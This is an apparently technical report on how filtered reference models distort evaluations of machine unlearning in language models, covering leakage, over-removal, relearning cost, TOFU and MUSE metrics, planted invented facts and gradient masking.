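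Using the same list of possible answers for every question can reduce shortcuts. Marosi and Antal tested knowledge of capital cities with 816 prompts, each scored against the same 102 answers. A model cannot infer the answer for a particular country from the list alone, although it may still favour famous cities.

A long list of questions also makes small amounts of knowledge easier to detect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 2% of the questions in a 1,000-question test and guesses the rest.

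| Possible answers | Score from guessing | Expected score | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 26.5% | 1.4 points | 1.1 |
| 102 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.3 points | 6.3 |

With four options, the model's knowledge would probably be lost in the noise. With 102, it would stand out clearly.

#### Matched questions from a permitted field

A low score on eye disease could mean the filter worked, or the model is worse at medicine in general. The builder can check by adding questions on ear disease in the same format and at about the same difficulty. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 60% on both sets, and the reference model scores 35% on eyes and 55% on ears. The drop on ears is five points, so only about 20 of the 25 points lost on eyes are specific to the target. The loss on ears could come from over-removal, and the builder should report it too.

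Rathi and Radford compared the model's free-form answers to health questions with its answers to Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They chose Alpaca because it is worded like the health questions, and they used a language model to remove its medical instructions. Filtering the training data caused no major drop on the remaining instructions, so the poor answers to health questions did not come from a general inability to answer questions.

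A set of questions about invented diseases would measure test-taking skill. The people who wrote the questions about real diseases should write these in the same style, choosing one option as correct. No model can have learned the answers, so any score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing must come from clues in the wording. If the reference model scores 33% on invented diseases and 34% on real ones, it shows little sign of leftover knowledge.

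#### Relearning cost

Relearning can reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't show, as it did with the bilingual model's Korean. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 training runs that started from models scoring near the bottom of their scale. When they compared two runs, the starting scores predicted which would need less data to learn the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Small chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much further training as models that had trained on none, though this estimate is based on few runs at the 3% setting.

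A model needs less data to learn the target knowledge as it gets better at everything else. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included the names of capital cities, but did not train it to predict a name where it answered which city was a country's capital. They then took checkpoints from different points in this training and taught each one the capitals. The last three checkpoints needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% as much data as a model starting from scratch. The amount fell about eightfold across these checkpoints, even though the model had no direct training on the answers between them. A reference model that relearns faster than an earlier one may simply be a better model, so the builder should compare models with similar loss on permitted text.

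A model may also relearn quickly because it gets used to the style of the text. Marosi and Antal controlled for this by also teaching their models a shuffled version of the facts, in which each country had the wrong capital. A model starting from scratch needed 1.3 times as much data to learn the shuffled version as the true one, while the finished model needed 12 times as much. Since the two versions had the same style, the finished model must have picked up something about the true capitals from the rest of its training.

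A builder could do the same with eye drops and their manufacturers, teaching one copy of the reference model the true pairs and another copy shuffled pairs. If the first copy learned much faster, that would suggest leakage, because the model could hardly infer the true pairs from general science. When the facts are less arbitrary, a model could learn the true ones faster because of what it learned from permitted text. For example, the chess models learned the true replies to check 2.4 to 16 times faster than a shuffled rule, even though they had never trained on those replies.

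The result also depends on how catching up is measured. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models quickly matched the unfiltered ones' loss on medical papers, but O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs on biology questions and found that they had still not caught up after training on 305 million tokens of target papers. The two studies used different models and subjects, but the style of a set of papers is probably much easier to learn than the facts in them.

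#### Tests of internal activity

Builders can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe that tests only whether the model recognises the subject can wrongly suggest leftover knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that probes could tell medical text from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, which may be because the filtered models process unfamiliar words differently. Probes were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, so distinctions within the subject make a better test.

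### Answers from a supplied passage

When a reference model finds the answer in a passage supplied with the question, a correct response is not evidence of leakage, because the fact came from the prompt rather than the training corpus. Similarly, someone who answers a question about a rare eye disease after reading a leaflet about it has not shown that they knew the answer beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test that makes this distinction. They gave a language model 1,000 abstracts of target papers and had it write a multiple-choice question for each. The instructions asked for questions that experts could answer without the abstract and that other people would find hard without it but trivial with it. They also asked for options of similar length, with the correct one preferably not the longest. The filtered models succeeded when given the abstracts, which is a limitation of filtering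 for someone worried about misuse, since a user can supply the missing information.

The open-book version is a useful control for a reference model. If the model answers correctly with the passage and fails without it, it probably lacks the facts rather than the ability to understand the question. The builder can also change the passage, for example by replacing the true manufacturer of an eye drop with an invented one. A model that relies on the passage will give the invented name, so an answer with the real name is evidence of leftover knowledge.

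### When the filter also selects the test

A test can miss leakage if the builder uses the same tool to filter the corpus and choose the test material. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this risk in their study. They used a classifier to choose which web documents to remove from the training corpus, and used its scores to divide the held-out web documents into medical and general test sets.

If the classifier doesn't recognise newspaper columns about cloudy lenses as medical, they stay in the training corpus, and similar columns in the held-out data go into the general test set. A model that learns about cataracts from them will do slightly better on general text, while the medical test set contains no such columns to reveal what it learned. The leak would look like well-preserved general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models had slightly lower loss on the general set than the unfiltered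 ones (by 0.02 to 0.03). This is probably because the filtered models trained on more text of that kind, but the measurement can't rule out that missed medical text also contributed.

They also tested the models on medical papers and exams from other sources. This is only a partial check, because a filter that catches specialist writing well but everyday writing badly could still appear effective on these tests.

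Rathi and Radford's test of loss on medical papers has a similar weakness. They removed non-medical words from the test text with the same labelling method that produced the training labels for their token filter. If the method mislabels some kind of medical phrase as non-medical, the filter may leave such phrases in the training corpus while the cleaning removes them from the test.

Deep Ignorance builds its blocklist from a collection that includes papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter should therefore be especially good at removing the facts tested, so a score at chance is weaker evidence that the model lacks facts from other sources.

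To avoid these shared blind spots, the builder should have someone who hasn't seen the blocklist or the classifier's training data write the test. That person could start from questions that patients ask at an eye clinic and record a document that answers each one. The builder can then run the filter on those documents and report two scores, one for questions whose source the filter removes and one for questions whose source it keeps. Suppose the reference model scores 26% on 900 questions in the first group and 55% on 100 questions in the second. The overall score would be 28.9%, which looks close to guessing, although the model can answer many of the questions whose sources the filter misses. If the builder removes planted documents that got past the filter before training, they can also serve as held-out text of the kind the filter misses.

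## How an imperfect reference distorts a comparison

An evaluator usually judges removal by subtracting the reference model's score from the unlearned model's. A gap near zero counts as success, a positive gap suggests that target knowledge remains, and a negative gap suggests damage. This assumes that the reference scores the same as a truly ignorant model, meaning one trained on the same corpus with only the target text removed.

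### The error in a difference

Let *I* be the truly ignorant model's score on a test of the target knowledge. Leakage raises the reference's score by an amount *L*. Over-removal lowers it by an amount *O*, because a model that knows the neighbouring subjects can work out some of the answers. The reference's score *R* is then

*R* = *I* + *L* − *O*

If the unlearned model scores *U*, the evaluator wants to know *U* − *I*, but measures

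*U* − *R* = (*U* − *I*) − *L* + *O*

Leakage makes the measured gap too small, and over-removal makes it too large. In these invented cases, a truly ignorant model would score 30.

| Leakage | Over-removal | Reference | Unlearned model | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 0 | +4 |
| 0 | 3 | 27 | 30 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

When leakage is 4 points, the unlearned model passes even though it has kept 4 points of target knowledge. A clean model that scored 30 would have a gap of −4 and look damaged, so ranking methods by closeness to this reference would favor the method that removed less target knowledge.

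When over-removal is 3 points, the clean model appears to contain hidden knowledge because it scores 3 points higher than the reference. The difference comes from permitted subjects that the filter removed from the reference's training data.

When the two errors are equal, they cancel out in the score but may still affect relearning. Text the filter missed helps the reference learn the target faster, and the loss of neighbouring subjects slows it down, but these effects may differ in size. Suppose a truly ignorant model needs 100 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one. If leakage reduces that number by 20 million for the reference and over-removal adds 5 million, the reference needs 85 million. A cleanly unlearned model that needs 100 million would then seem harder to teach than a model that never had the knowledge.

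The formula is a simplification. The effects of leakage and over-removal may not be additive, since a model that has lost its knowledge of pharmacology may learn less from a leaked page about eye drops. Scores also can't fall far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. If a truly ignorant model scores 26%, over-removal can lower that by only about a point, while leakage can raise it by much more.

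The unlearned model can have both kinds of error too. A score of 30 could mean it has kept target knowledge worth 4 points and lost permitted knowledge worth 4 points. A single test of the target wouldn't reveal this, even with a perfect reference.

### What over-removal did to the Wikipedia models

The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues includes two filtered models for the same target. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad filter also removed the neighbouring sciences.

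The researchers fitted a curve for each subject to unfiltered models of four sizes, and used it to convert losses to equivalent computation. On each curve, loss is proportional to *C* to the power −*β*, where *C* is training computation. The table gives the difference from the full unfiltered run, averaged over three runs. It includes a model trained with gradient masking, which confines target knowledge to removable parts of the network.

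| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | −95% | −7% | +10% |
| Broad filter | −96% | −67% | +15% |
| Gradient masking | −99% | −38% | −5% |

Removing the related articles could lower the biology figure by reducing leakage or through over-removal, which takes out chemistry and medicine that help a model understand biology. The figure hardly changed, so neither seems to have had much effect on this measure. In the neighbouring sciences, though, the loss grew from 7% to 67%.

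Some of that loss would occur in a truly ignorant model too. Shilov and colleagues point out that removing biology inevitably makes a model worse at related subjects, and they expect a perfect filter to carry a larger penalty than the narrow filter's 7%. The truly ignorant model would therefore probably perform between the two filtered ones on the neighbouring sciences.

The choice of reference strongly affects judgments of side effects. An unlearning method that reduced capability in the neighbouring sciences by 10% would look about right compared with the narrow-filter model, but would seem to have kept far too much compared with the broad-filter model. *Position* recommends treating a capability that the unlearned model has and the reference lacks as a sign of remaining influence from the forget set. That is sensible when the reference is an exact retrained model, but with the broad-filter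 model it would mean counting ordinary chemistry as leftover biology. The paper adds that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference has, which would mean keeping any target facts that leaked into the reference.

General knowledge improved because every model trained for the same number of steps, so other text replaced the removed articles. An unlearned model that started from the unfiltered one has not trained on this extra text, so it would appear to have lost general knowledge even if the unlearning had done no harm. Converting loss to computation also makes this difference look larger than it is. If *β* were 0.1 (an invented value), a 10% difference in computation would correspond to a difference in loss of less than 1%.

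Gradient masking seems to have removed more biology than either filter. No method should leave a model knowing less biology than one that never learned any, so either the filtered models learned some from the articles the filters kept, or masking damaged the model in other ways. Both probably contributed. Masking did remove some general knowledge (5% in one place in the paper and 6% in another). But in the bilingual experiment, where a perfect filter was possible, masking came close to the perfectly filtered model without surpassing it, which makes leakage in the Wikipedia references more likely.

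### One relearning test, two references

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much training each model needed to relearn biology. They fine-tuned each one on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's. One of the models was a copy of the unfiltered model that they had treated with the unlearning method RMU.

| Model | Biology tokens needed | Compared with narrow filter | Compared with broad filter |
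|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 15% | 14% |
| Narrow filter | 85 million | | |
| Broad filter | 92 million | | |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 108% | 100% |

Either reference leads to the conclusion that RMU left much of the knowledge in place. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text to relearn it as a model that had not trained on biology articles. Leakage can't explain this gap, because it would make the references relearn faster and so shrink the gap. For RMU to have worked, over-removal or some other weakness would have to have increased more than sixfold the amount of text the narrow-filter model needed. That is hard to believe, because this model lost only 7% on neighbouring sciences and gained on general knowledge.

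How well gradient masking appears to work depends on the reference. It looks better than never having trained on biology when compared with the narrow-filter model, but equally good when compared with the broad-filter model. The two references differ by only 25 fine-tuning steps (325 and 350). All the reported step counts are multiples of 25, so this difference may be no more than one measurement interval.

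A further test suggests that general ability explains the masked model's apparent advantage. The masked model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, which were slightly worse at general knowledge than the masked model. They used the checkpoints after 8,500 of 9,689 training steps for the narrow filter and 8,000 for the broad one. In this comparison, the masked model and the narrow-filter model took about the same number of steps to relearn the target knowledge.

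### TOFU and the p-value as a score

Unlearning benchmarks often reduce the comparison to a single number, which makes an error in the reference harder to see. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned one model on all 200 authors and a reference on all but 2, 10 or 20. An unlearning method then has to make the first model forget the authors left out of the reference's training data.

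Because the authors are fictional, the reference model can't have learned about them elsewhere, but it might still guess details about them correctly. In an early version of the data, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975. A model trained on the other authors could have learned this pattern and guessed the birth years of the authors left out of its training data. The researchers fixed this by choosing birthplaces, birth years and other details themselves.

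The main measure starts from a truth ratio for each question. This is the average probability that a model assigns to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it assigns to a rewording of the right one, with an adjustment for length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right answer gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has learned the answers will have many low ratios.

The evaluator collects the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference and compares them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios below that value, then uses the largest difference. The resulting p-value is called forget quality. It is high when the test finds no clear difference between the two models, and a value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass. *TULIP* (2026) still uses this measure.

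A reference model trained on a filtered web corpus could easily learn some of the target knowledge. TOFU rules this out because its authors are invented. Suppose the reference has learned the answers to 15% of the questions, so the largest difference between it and a truly ignorant model is 0.15. The table gives the approximate p-value for the truly ignorant model.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality of a truly ignorant model | Result at 0.05 |
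|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.76 | Pass |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 | Fail |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | Fail |

A model that still knew the same 15% of the answers would score close to 1 on all three. With enough questions, the leak therefore reverses the result, but with only 40 the test can't detect the difference and both models pass. Forget quality depends on both the size of the difference and the number of questions, and an evaluator who sees only the p-value can't tell how much each contributed.

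### MUSE and division by the reference

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) test the removal of BBC news articles and of the Harry Potter books in *MUSE*. For each, their retrained model is an existing language model fine-tuned only on the retained text. To keep the target out of the earlier training, they chose a model released before the news articles appeared and, for the books, a model whose pretraining data did not contain them.

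The model retrained without the books still scored 28.9 on questions about them, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answers. The retained text consists of fan-wiki articles about the same stories, so it probably taught the model some of the answers. That is acceptable if the target is a specific set of books, but it would be leakage if the target were knowledge of the stories.

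MUSE reports memorisation as a percentage difference from the retrained model. Under the formula, a truly ignorant model would have an error of (*O* − *L*)/*R*. In the hypothetical cases, leakage of 4 would make that model's memorisation look 12% too low, and over-removal of 3 would make it look 11% too high.

Division matters more in PrivLeak, the benchmark's measure of whether someone could tell that a model had trained on the forget set. The Min-K% Prob attack scores how familiar a passage seems to a model, based on the words the model finds least likely. The evaluator pairs passages from the forget set with similar passages the model never saw. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the forget-set passage seems less familiar. It should be about 0.5 for a model that trained on neither passage, and it was close to 0 for the model trained on the news articles. PrivLeak is the unlearned model's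 AUC minus the retrained model's AUC, divided by the retrained model's AUC. A model passes if its PrivLeak is within 5% of zero.

| Retrained model's AUC | PrivLeak of a model with an AUC of 0.50 | AUC values that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 0.47 | +6% | about 0.45 to 0.49 |
| 0.40 | +25% | 0.38 to 0.42 |

The middle row uses the actual figure for the news articles. An unlearned model that gave the attacker no advantage over guessing would fail there, because it would seem to have forgotten too much. Gradient ascent had a PrivLeak of 5.2%, just outside the limit, although its AUC of about 0.49 was closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's. It had also destroyed the model, which scored zero on the retained text. Lee, Huang and colleagues compare with the retrained model because the two sets of passages may differ in ways unrelated to training, which would move even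 a clean model's AUC away from 0.5. This is a good reason if the baseline is accurate.

The last row represents a reference with leakage. If some forget-set passages stayed in its corpus, it would respond to them as training text, and its AUC would fall. A clean model would fail by a wide margin against this reference, while a model with the same leftover traces would get a perfect score. The passing range would also narrow, because it is 5% of the reference's AUC.

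Recent papers report PrivLeak with more precision than a single reference can support. *GROM* (2026) reports a value of −0.22% and describes it as close to the ideal of zero. With a retrained AUC near 0.5, that is an AUC difference of about 0.001. If another training run moved the retrained model's AUC by 0.01, PrivLeak would change by about two percentage points, roughly ten times the reported value. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack's results can depend on which passages the evaluator selects and can vary widely between random samples.

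The same reference also affects MUSE's measure of general usefulness. For the books, the retrained model scored 74.5 on questions about the retained wiki articles, and the original model scored 66.9. Fine-tuning on the wiki alone probably made the retrained model more specialised. One unlearning method, which subtracts a direction associated with the books from the model's weights, scored 64.7. MUSE reports this as a 13% loss relative to the retrained model, but the loss relative to the original model is 3%, so most of the gap existed before unlearning began.

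The retrained model also determines how long some methods run. Lee, Huang and colleagues stop gradient ascent and related methods at the first epoch in which the score on retained text falls below the retrained model's. For the books, the original model already scores below that level, so the rule, taken literally, stops every run after one epoch unless that epoch raises the score by nearly eight points. An error in the reference can therefore change both the unlearned model and its evaluation.

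### What later critiques fix

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that TOFU's measure, forget quality, depends on the wording of the answers. They used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU data. The logarithm of forget quality, where 0 is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model could still reproduce answers from the forget set in full. When they replaced the reworded answers in the measure with the original ones, the logarithm fell to −31.05.

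Their alternative, FADE, doesn't need prepared answers. Each model generates its own, 100 per question, and FADE measures how much less probability each model assigns to the other's answers than to its own. FADE is zero when every answer has the same probability under both models. By this measure, methods that seemed successful in TOFU often moved a model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

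They found something similar with image generators. When asked for a picture in the style of Van Gogh, models that had never trained on that style produced the same wrong style across training runs, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods fooled a style classifier 98% and 100% of the time, but their pictures didn't look like those of the ignorant models.

FADE is a better comparison, but it can't correct for a bad reference, because it scores a model by how closely it matches the retrained one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a truly ignorant model gives the right one a probability of 25%. If leakage has raised the reference's probability to 50%, the ignorant model gets a FADE of 0.27, while a model that has kept enough knowledge to give 50% gets a perfect score of zero. A more sensitive measure may penalise the ignorant model more reliably,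 since it detects differences that a few fixed answers would miss.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests the metrics themselves and releases more than 450 model checkpoints. Researchers could use a collection like this to recalculate each metric with a reference model deliberately trained on part of the forget set.

### Unequal data and repeated text

A filtered corpus is shorter than the original, so the two models can't match in both training steps and passes over the retained text. *Position* asks researchers to state where their reference came from and to train it with matched hyperparameters, but this doesn't settle whether to match steps or passes.

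O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, but their blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents from the filtered model's data. If those documents were of average length, matching the token count took about 1.09 passes over the rest, so about one in eleven of the remaining documents was used twice. The flagged documents were probably longer than average, which would mean more repetition.

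In the Wikipedia experiment, the corpus had 3.7 billion tokens, and the training settings imply that each model trained on about 5.1 billion. The unfiltered model therefore made about 1.37 passes over its training text and the narrow-filter model about 1.43, or fewer if the researchers padded short articles. Much of the text used to fill the training budget was probably repeated.

Repeating text from the filtered corpus also repeats text that the filter missed, such as a newspaper column on cataracts, which slightly increases leakage. The effect is probably small here because the repetition amounts to less than a tenth of a pass. It would matter more if the filter removed half the corpus.

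Stopping after one pass avoids the repetition, but the reference then trains for fewer steps and may be weaker in general. This could lower its score on the target in the same way as over-removal. If new documents fill the gap instead, the reference learns permitted material that the unlearned model never saw. For example, the replacement documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in annealing gave their mixed model extra practice with text close to the target.

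Matching the number of passes over the retained text seems fairer for judging harm to other subjects, because both models have then read that text equally often. But equal general ability matters more when judging target knowledge, as the relearning test with earlier checkpoints showed.

### Training order and random seeds

Two models can differ even if they trained on the same text. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of several models on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then used the same method to make each copy unlearn the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when that dataset had come first, but by 2.9 when it had come last.

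They also proved, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives two such models exponentially further apart, so at some point they can't both be close to the same retrained model. The proof covers only methods that train on the forget set alone, and many methods also train on retained text. Still, a gap between an unlearned model and its reference may partly reflect when the original model learned the target. That timing can't affect the reference, which never learned the target.

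Chance is a more familiar problem. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so each run gives slightly different scores. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. Researchers commonly repeat the unlearning but start from a single original model. With *m* original models and *k* unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

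(*σ*²(training) + *σ*²(unlearning)/*k*)/*m*

Increasing *k*, the number of unlearning runs per original model, can't reduce the variance that comes from training the original model. For the unlearning method UNSIR, the variance in forget-set accuracy was 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning. The average of ten unlearning runs from one original model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the average of one run from each of ten original models.

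Lanyon and colleagues found that the retrained model's scores usually varied less than the unlearned models' scores. This gives some support to using a single reference, but the finding comes from small image classifiers.

Using more seeds is easier when the reference only needs fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. But few builders could afford to pretrain a filtered model on 550 billion tokens five times.

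Even five references would not remove the errors that come from the filter. Suppose the scores of both the unlearned model and the reference vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run of each, the gap between them has a 95% range of about 4.2 points either way, enough to hide 4 points of leakage. With five independent runs of each, the range shrinks to about 1.9 points. But all five references trained on the same text that the filter missed, so a clean model would still appear to score about 4 points too low, and the evaluator would be more confident in that wrong result.

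## Building references that show their own error

A builder can expose a filter's mistakes by varying the filter, varying the amount of text it misses, or planting text whose content is known in advance. The builder can also train on the target text and confine what the model learns from it to parameters that can be deleted. Planting text takes far less compute than the other options because it needs no extra training run. Training with extra seeds can't reveal the filter's mistakes.

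### Filters of graded strictness

The Deep Ignorance models already form a graded series. In pretraining, the loosest filter removed 0.94% of documents and the strictest removed 8.42%. Because the filters share a blocklist and a classifier, a stricter filter removes everything that a looser one does.

An evaluator can compare an unlearned model with each reference and accept a conclusion only if it holds against all of them. Four of the filtered models scored between 24.44% and 26.77% on the cloze test. An unlearned model that scored 31% would be more than four points above all four, so the choice of filter would hardly matter. One that scored 26% would be above three of the references and below the fourth.

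Even a very loose filter is useful. The loosest reference has the most leakage and the least over-removal, so an unlearned model that still scores higher than it has probably kept target knowledge. The strictest reference is the safer comparison for claiming that unlearning went too far, because it tends to have the lowest score. O'Brien and colleagues' table of benchmark results for their filtered models omits the loosest one, so an evaluator would have to test it first.

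Agreement between the references is weaker evidence that removal succeeded. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few listed terms for any of the filters to flag them. If one of those documents was a newspaper column on cloudy lenses, all the references trained on it, and an unlearned model that retained only what such columns contain would match every reference. The series therefore needs at least one filter that doesn't rely on the listed terms. A token classifier run on every document would work, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that running one takes a small fraction of pretraining compute.

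The main cost is training another model on the result. One complete Deep Ignorance run took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 H100 processors, and a $476,000 compute contract covered the project's pretraining runs. Models with the same pretraining filter can share a pretraining run and need separate runs only for annealing, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model and the five filtered ones therefore need four pretraining runs and six annealing runs, which use 2.3 trillion tokens instead of the 3.3 trillion needed for six separate runs.

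O'Brien and colleagues also released the four models from before annealing. Another team could anneal one of them on newly filtered data in about 11 hours on the same hardware. This would test only for leaks in the annealing data, since the model would already have learned from whatever the pretraining filter missed.

### Extrapolating to zero missed text

A builder can't remove target text that the filter missed, but can easily add more. If the filter misses 5% of the target text, the builder can return a random selection of the removed target text to the corpus, so that one version contains 10% of the target text and another contains 20%. The builder then trains a model on each version and gives the models the same test.

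If the scores are 36 when the filter misses 20% of the text, 33 at 10% and 31.5 at 5%, each percentage point of missed text adds 0.3 points to the score. A straight line through the three results reaches 30 at zero, which is the estimated score for a model whose filter missed nothing. Statisticians correct for measurement error in a similar way, by adding more error and extrapolating back to none.

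The estimate is noisier than the scores it comes from. For these three shares, the best-fitting line's value at a share of zero equals the score for 5%, plus half the score for 10%, minus half the score for 20%. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, as on the 868-question test, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.0. The correction from 31.5 down to 30 has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger tests and several seeds would reduce the noise, but each seed adds three training runs.

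The straight line is also an assumption. In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the first missed stories had the largest effect. If the same is true here, the real curve could be steep below 5% and nearly straight above it. This table compares the line with one such curve, which starts from an invented true value of 26.

| Target text missed | Straight line | Curve that is steep at first |
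|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 1% | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 0% | 30.0 | 26.0 |

The three measured scores fit both equally well. A run at 1% would tell them apart, but the builder can't make one with a filter that misses 5%. The true value could instead be higher than 30 if a model learns almost nothing until the amount of missed text passes some threshold, as Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies.

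If the filter caught enough of the kind of text it tends to miss, such as columns and memoirs, the returned text should be of that kind, as with an exposure curve.

An error in the recall estimate matters too. If the builder thought the filter missed 5% of the target text but it actually missed 10%, the line would end at a corpus that still contained about 5% of that text. The result would look like an estimate for perfect filtering but would be an estimate for a filter with 95% recall.

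Presenting the extrapolated score as one more reference is therefore safer than presenting it as the true value. A builder can get some idea of the curve's shape by training small models on a target with complete labels, such as a language, because complete labels let the builder simulate a filter that misses any chosen share of the target text.

### Planting invented facts

A builder who invents facts knows exactly how many documents state each one. Suppose the builder of the ophthalmology model invents 400 eye diseases and gives each a treatment drawn at random from a list of 100. For 300 of the diseases, the builder adds 200 documents each to the unfiltered corpus, writing about 100 diseases in each of three styles. The other 100 diseases appear nowhere. After filtering and training, the builder asks the model to pick each disease's treatment from the full list. The results could look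 like this.

| Style of the documents | Planted per disease | Kept by the filter | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist English | 200 | 1 | 1% |
| Everyday English | 200 | 120 | 45% |
| German | 200 | 190 | 8% |
| Never planted | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The filter missed German text most often, but the model learned much more from everyday English. A builder who looked only at recall would probably have fixed the German first. The builder could also include 10 documents about some diseases and 1,000 about others, to see how many the model needs to learn a fact.

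Nobody knows what a truly ignorant model would score on real diseases. For the planted diseases, the ones that never appeared in training provide that score, so leakage in everyday English is 44 points. The same baseline can be used to judge an unlearned model if the original model trained on all the planted documents and the unlearning treated them like any other target text. Successful unlearning should return the model's score on the planted diseases to about 1%, however well the filtered reference does.

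Existing experiments use parts of this design. TOFU uses invented authors, but no filter had to find them. Shilov and colleagues set the share of missed Spanish stories themselves, so they did not measure what a real filter would miss.

At 300 tokens each, the 60,000 documents would total about 18 million tokens, or 0.003% of a 550-billion-token corpus. A language model could write them at little cost, but the builder has to plant them before training, because adding them later means training again.

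Invented topics may be easier or harder to filter than real ones. The blocklist contains "cataract" but not the name of a disease that doesn't exist, so the filter may miss a planted document where it would have caught a real one. But machine-written documents often sound like textbooks, which filters catch well. To reduce this mismatch, the builder can start from real documents of each type and change only the disease and its treatment, add invented names to the blocklist in the same proportion as real ones, and run the filter on both the original and edited documents. If it removes the same share of each, such as 40%, the planted documents are a fair test of that type of text.

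It is harder to check whether the model learns invented facts as easily as real ones. A model may learn that steroids cause cataracts partly from other documents about the lens of the eye, and no such documents exist for an invented disease. On the other hand, an invented disease may be easier to memorise if its name is unusual. Results on the planted facts are therefore better for comparing types of text than for predicting a score on real eye diseases.

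O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology papers. They had a language model rewrite each paper separately, and suspect that doing so failed to give the trained models coherent false beliefs, so all the documents about an invented disease should agree with one another. The false papers also often raised scores on the real test, so a builder should train a pair of small models, one with the planted documents and one without, and give both the test of real eye diseases.

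The builder should publish the list of invented diseases with the model, since users might otherwise mistake them for real ones. The list may then end up in other web corpora, so the next project will need to invent new diseases.

### Confining target knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering keeps target text away from the whole model, while gradient routing trains the model on that text but controls which parameters change. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter needed to improve the model's predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) blocked or weakened parts of this gradient, depending on the text.

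Gradient routing trains a model from scratch with extra neurons in some layers, and directs what the model learns from labelled target text towards those neurons. The extra neurons are then deleted, and the model is trained briefly on permitted text to repair some of the damage. In one test, the target was children's stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the training data. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining.

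#### How selective gradient masking works

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking. In their bilingual experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP hidden units in each layer for Spanish. They then treated each batch according to its label.

| Text | What happens when the model reads it | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
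| Labelled target text | The whole model takes part, but training discards the gradient for the ordinary parameters | Reserved only |
| Text known to be harmless | Training sets the reserved parameters to zero | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled text | Normal training | All |

Training on harmless text with the reserved parameters switched off teaches the model to work without them. After training, the researchers permanently set those parameters to zero. Target text that a classifier missed is in the unlabelled group, so it can change the ordinary parameters.

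The original method blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which also altered the gradients reaching earlier parts of the model. Selective masking calculates the full gradient, then discards the part for the ordinary parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that selective masking did less damage to permitted knowledge than the original method and let less target knowledge into the ordinary parameters.

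#### Why unlabelled text follows labelled text

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. The reserved parameters first learn some Spanish from labelled stories. When the model then trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, those parameters are active and already predict some of it correctly. This leaves less error for the ordinary parameters to correct, so more of what the model learns from the story goes into the reserved parameters.

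A small experiment shows that the effect can extend beyond the labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

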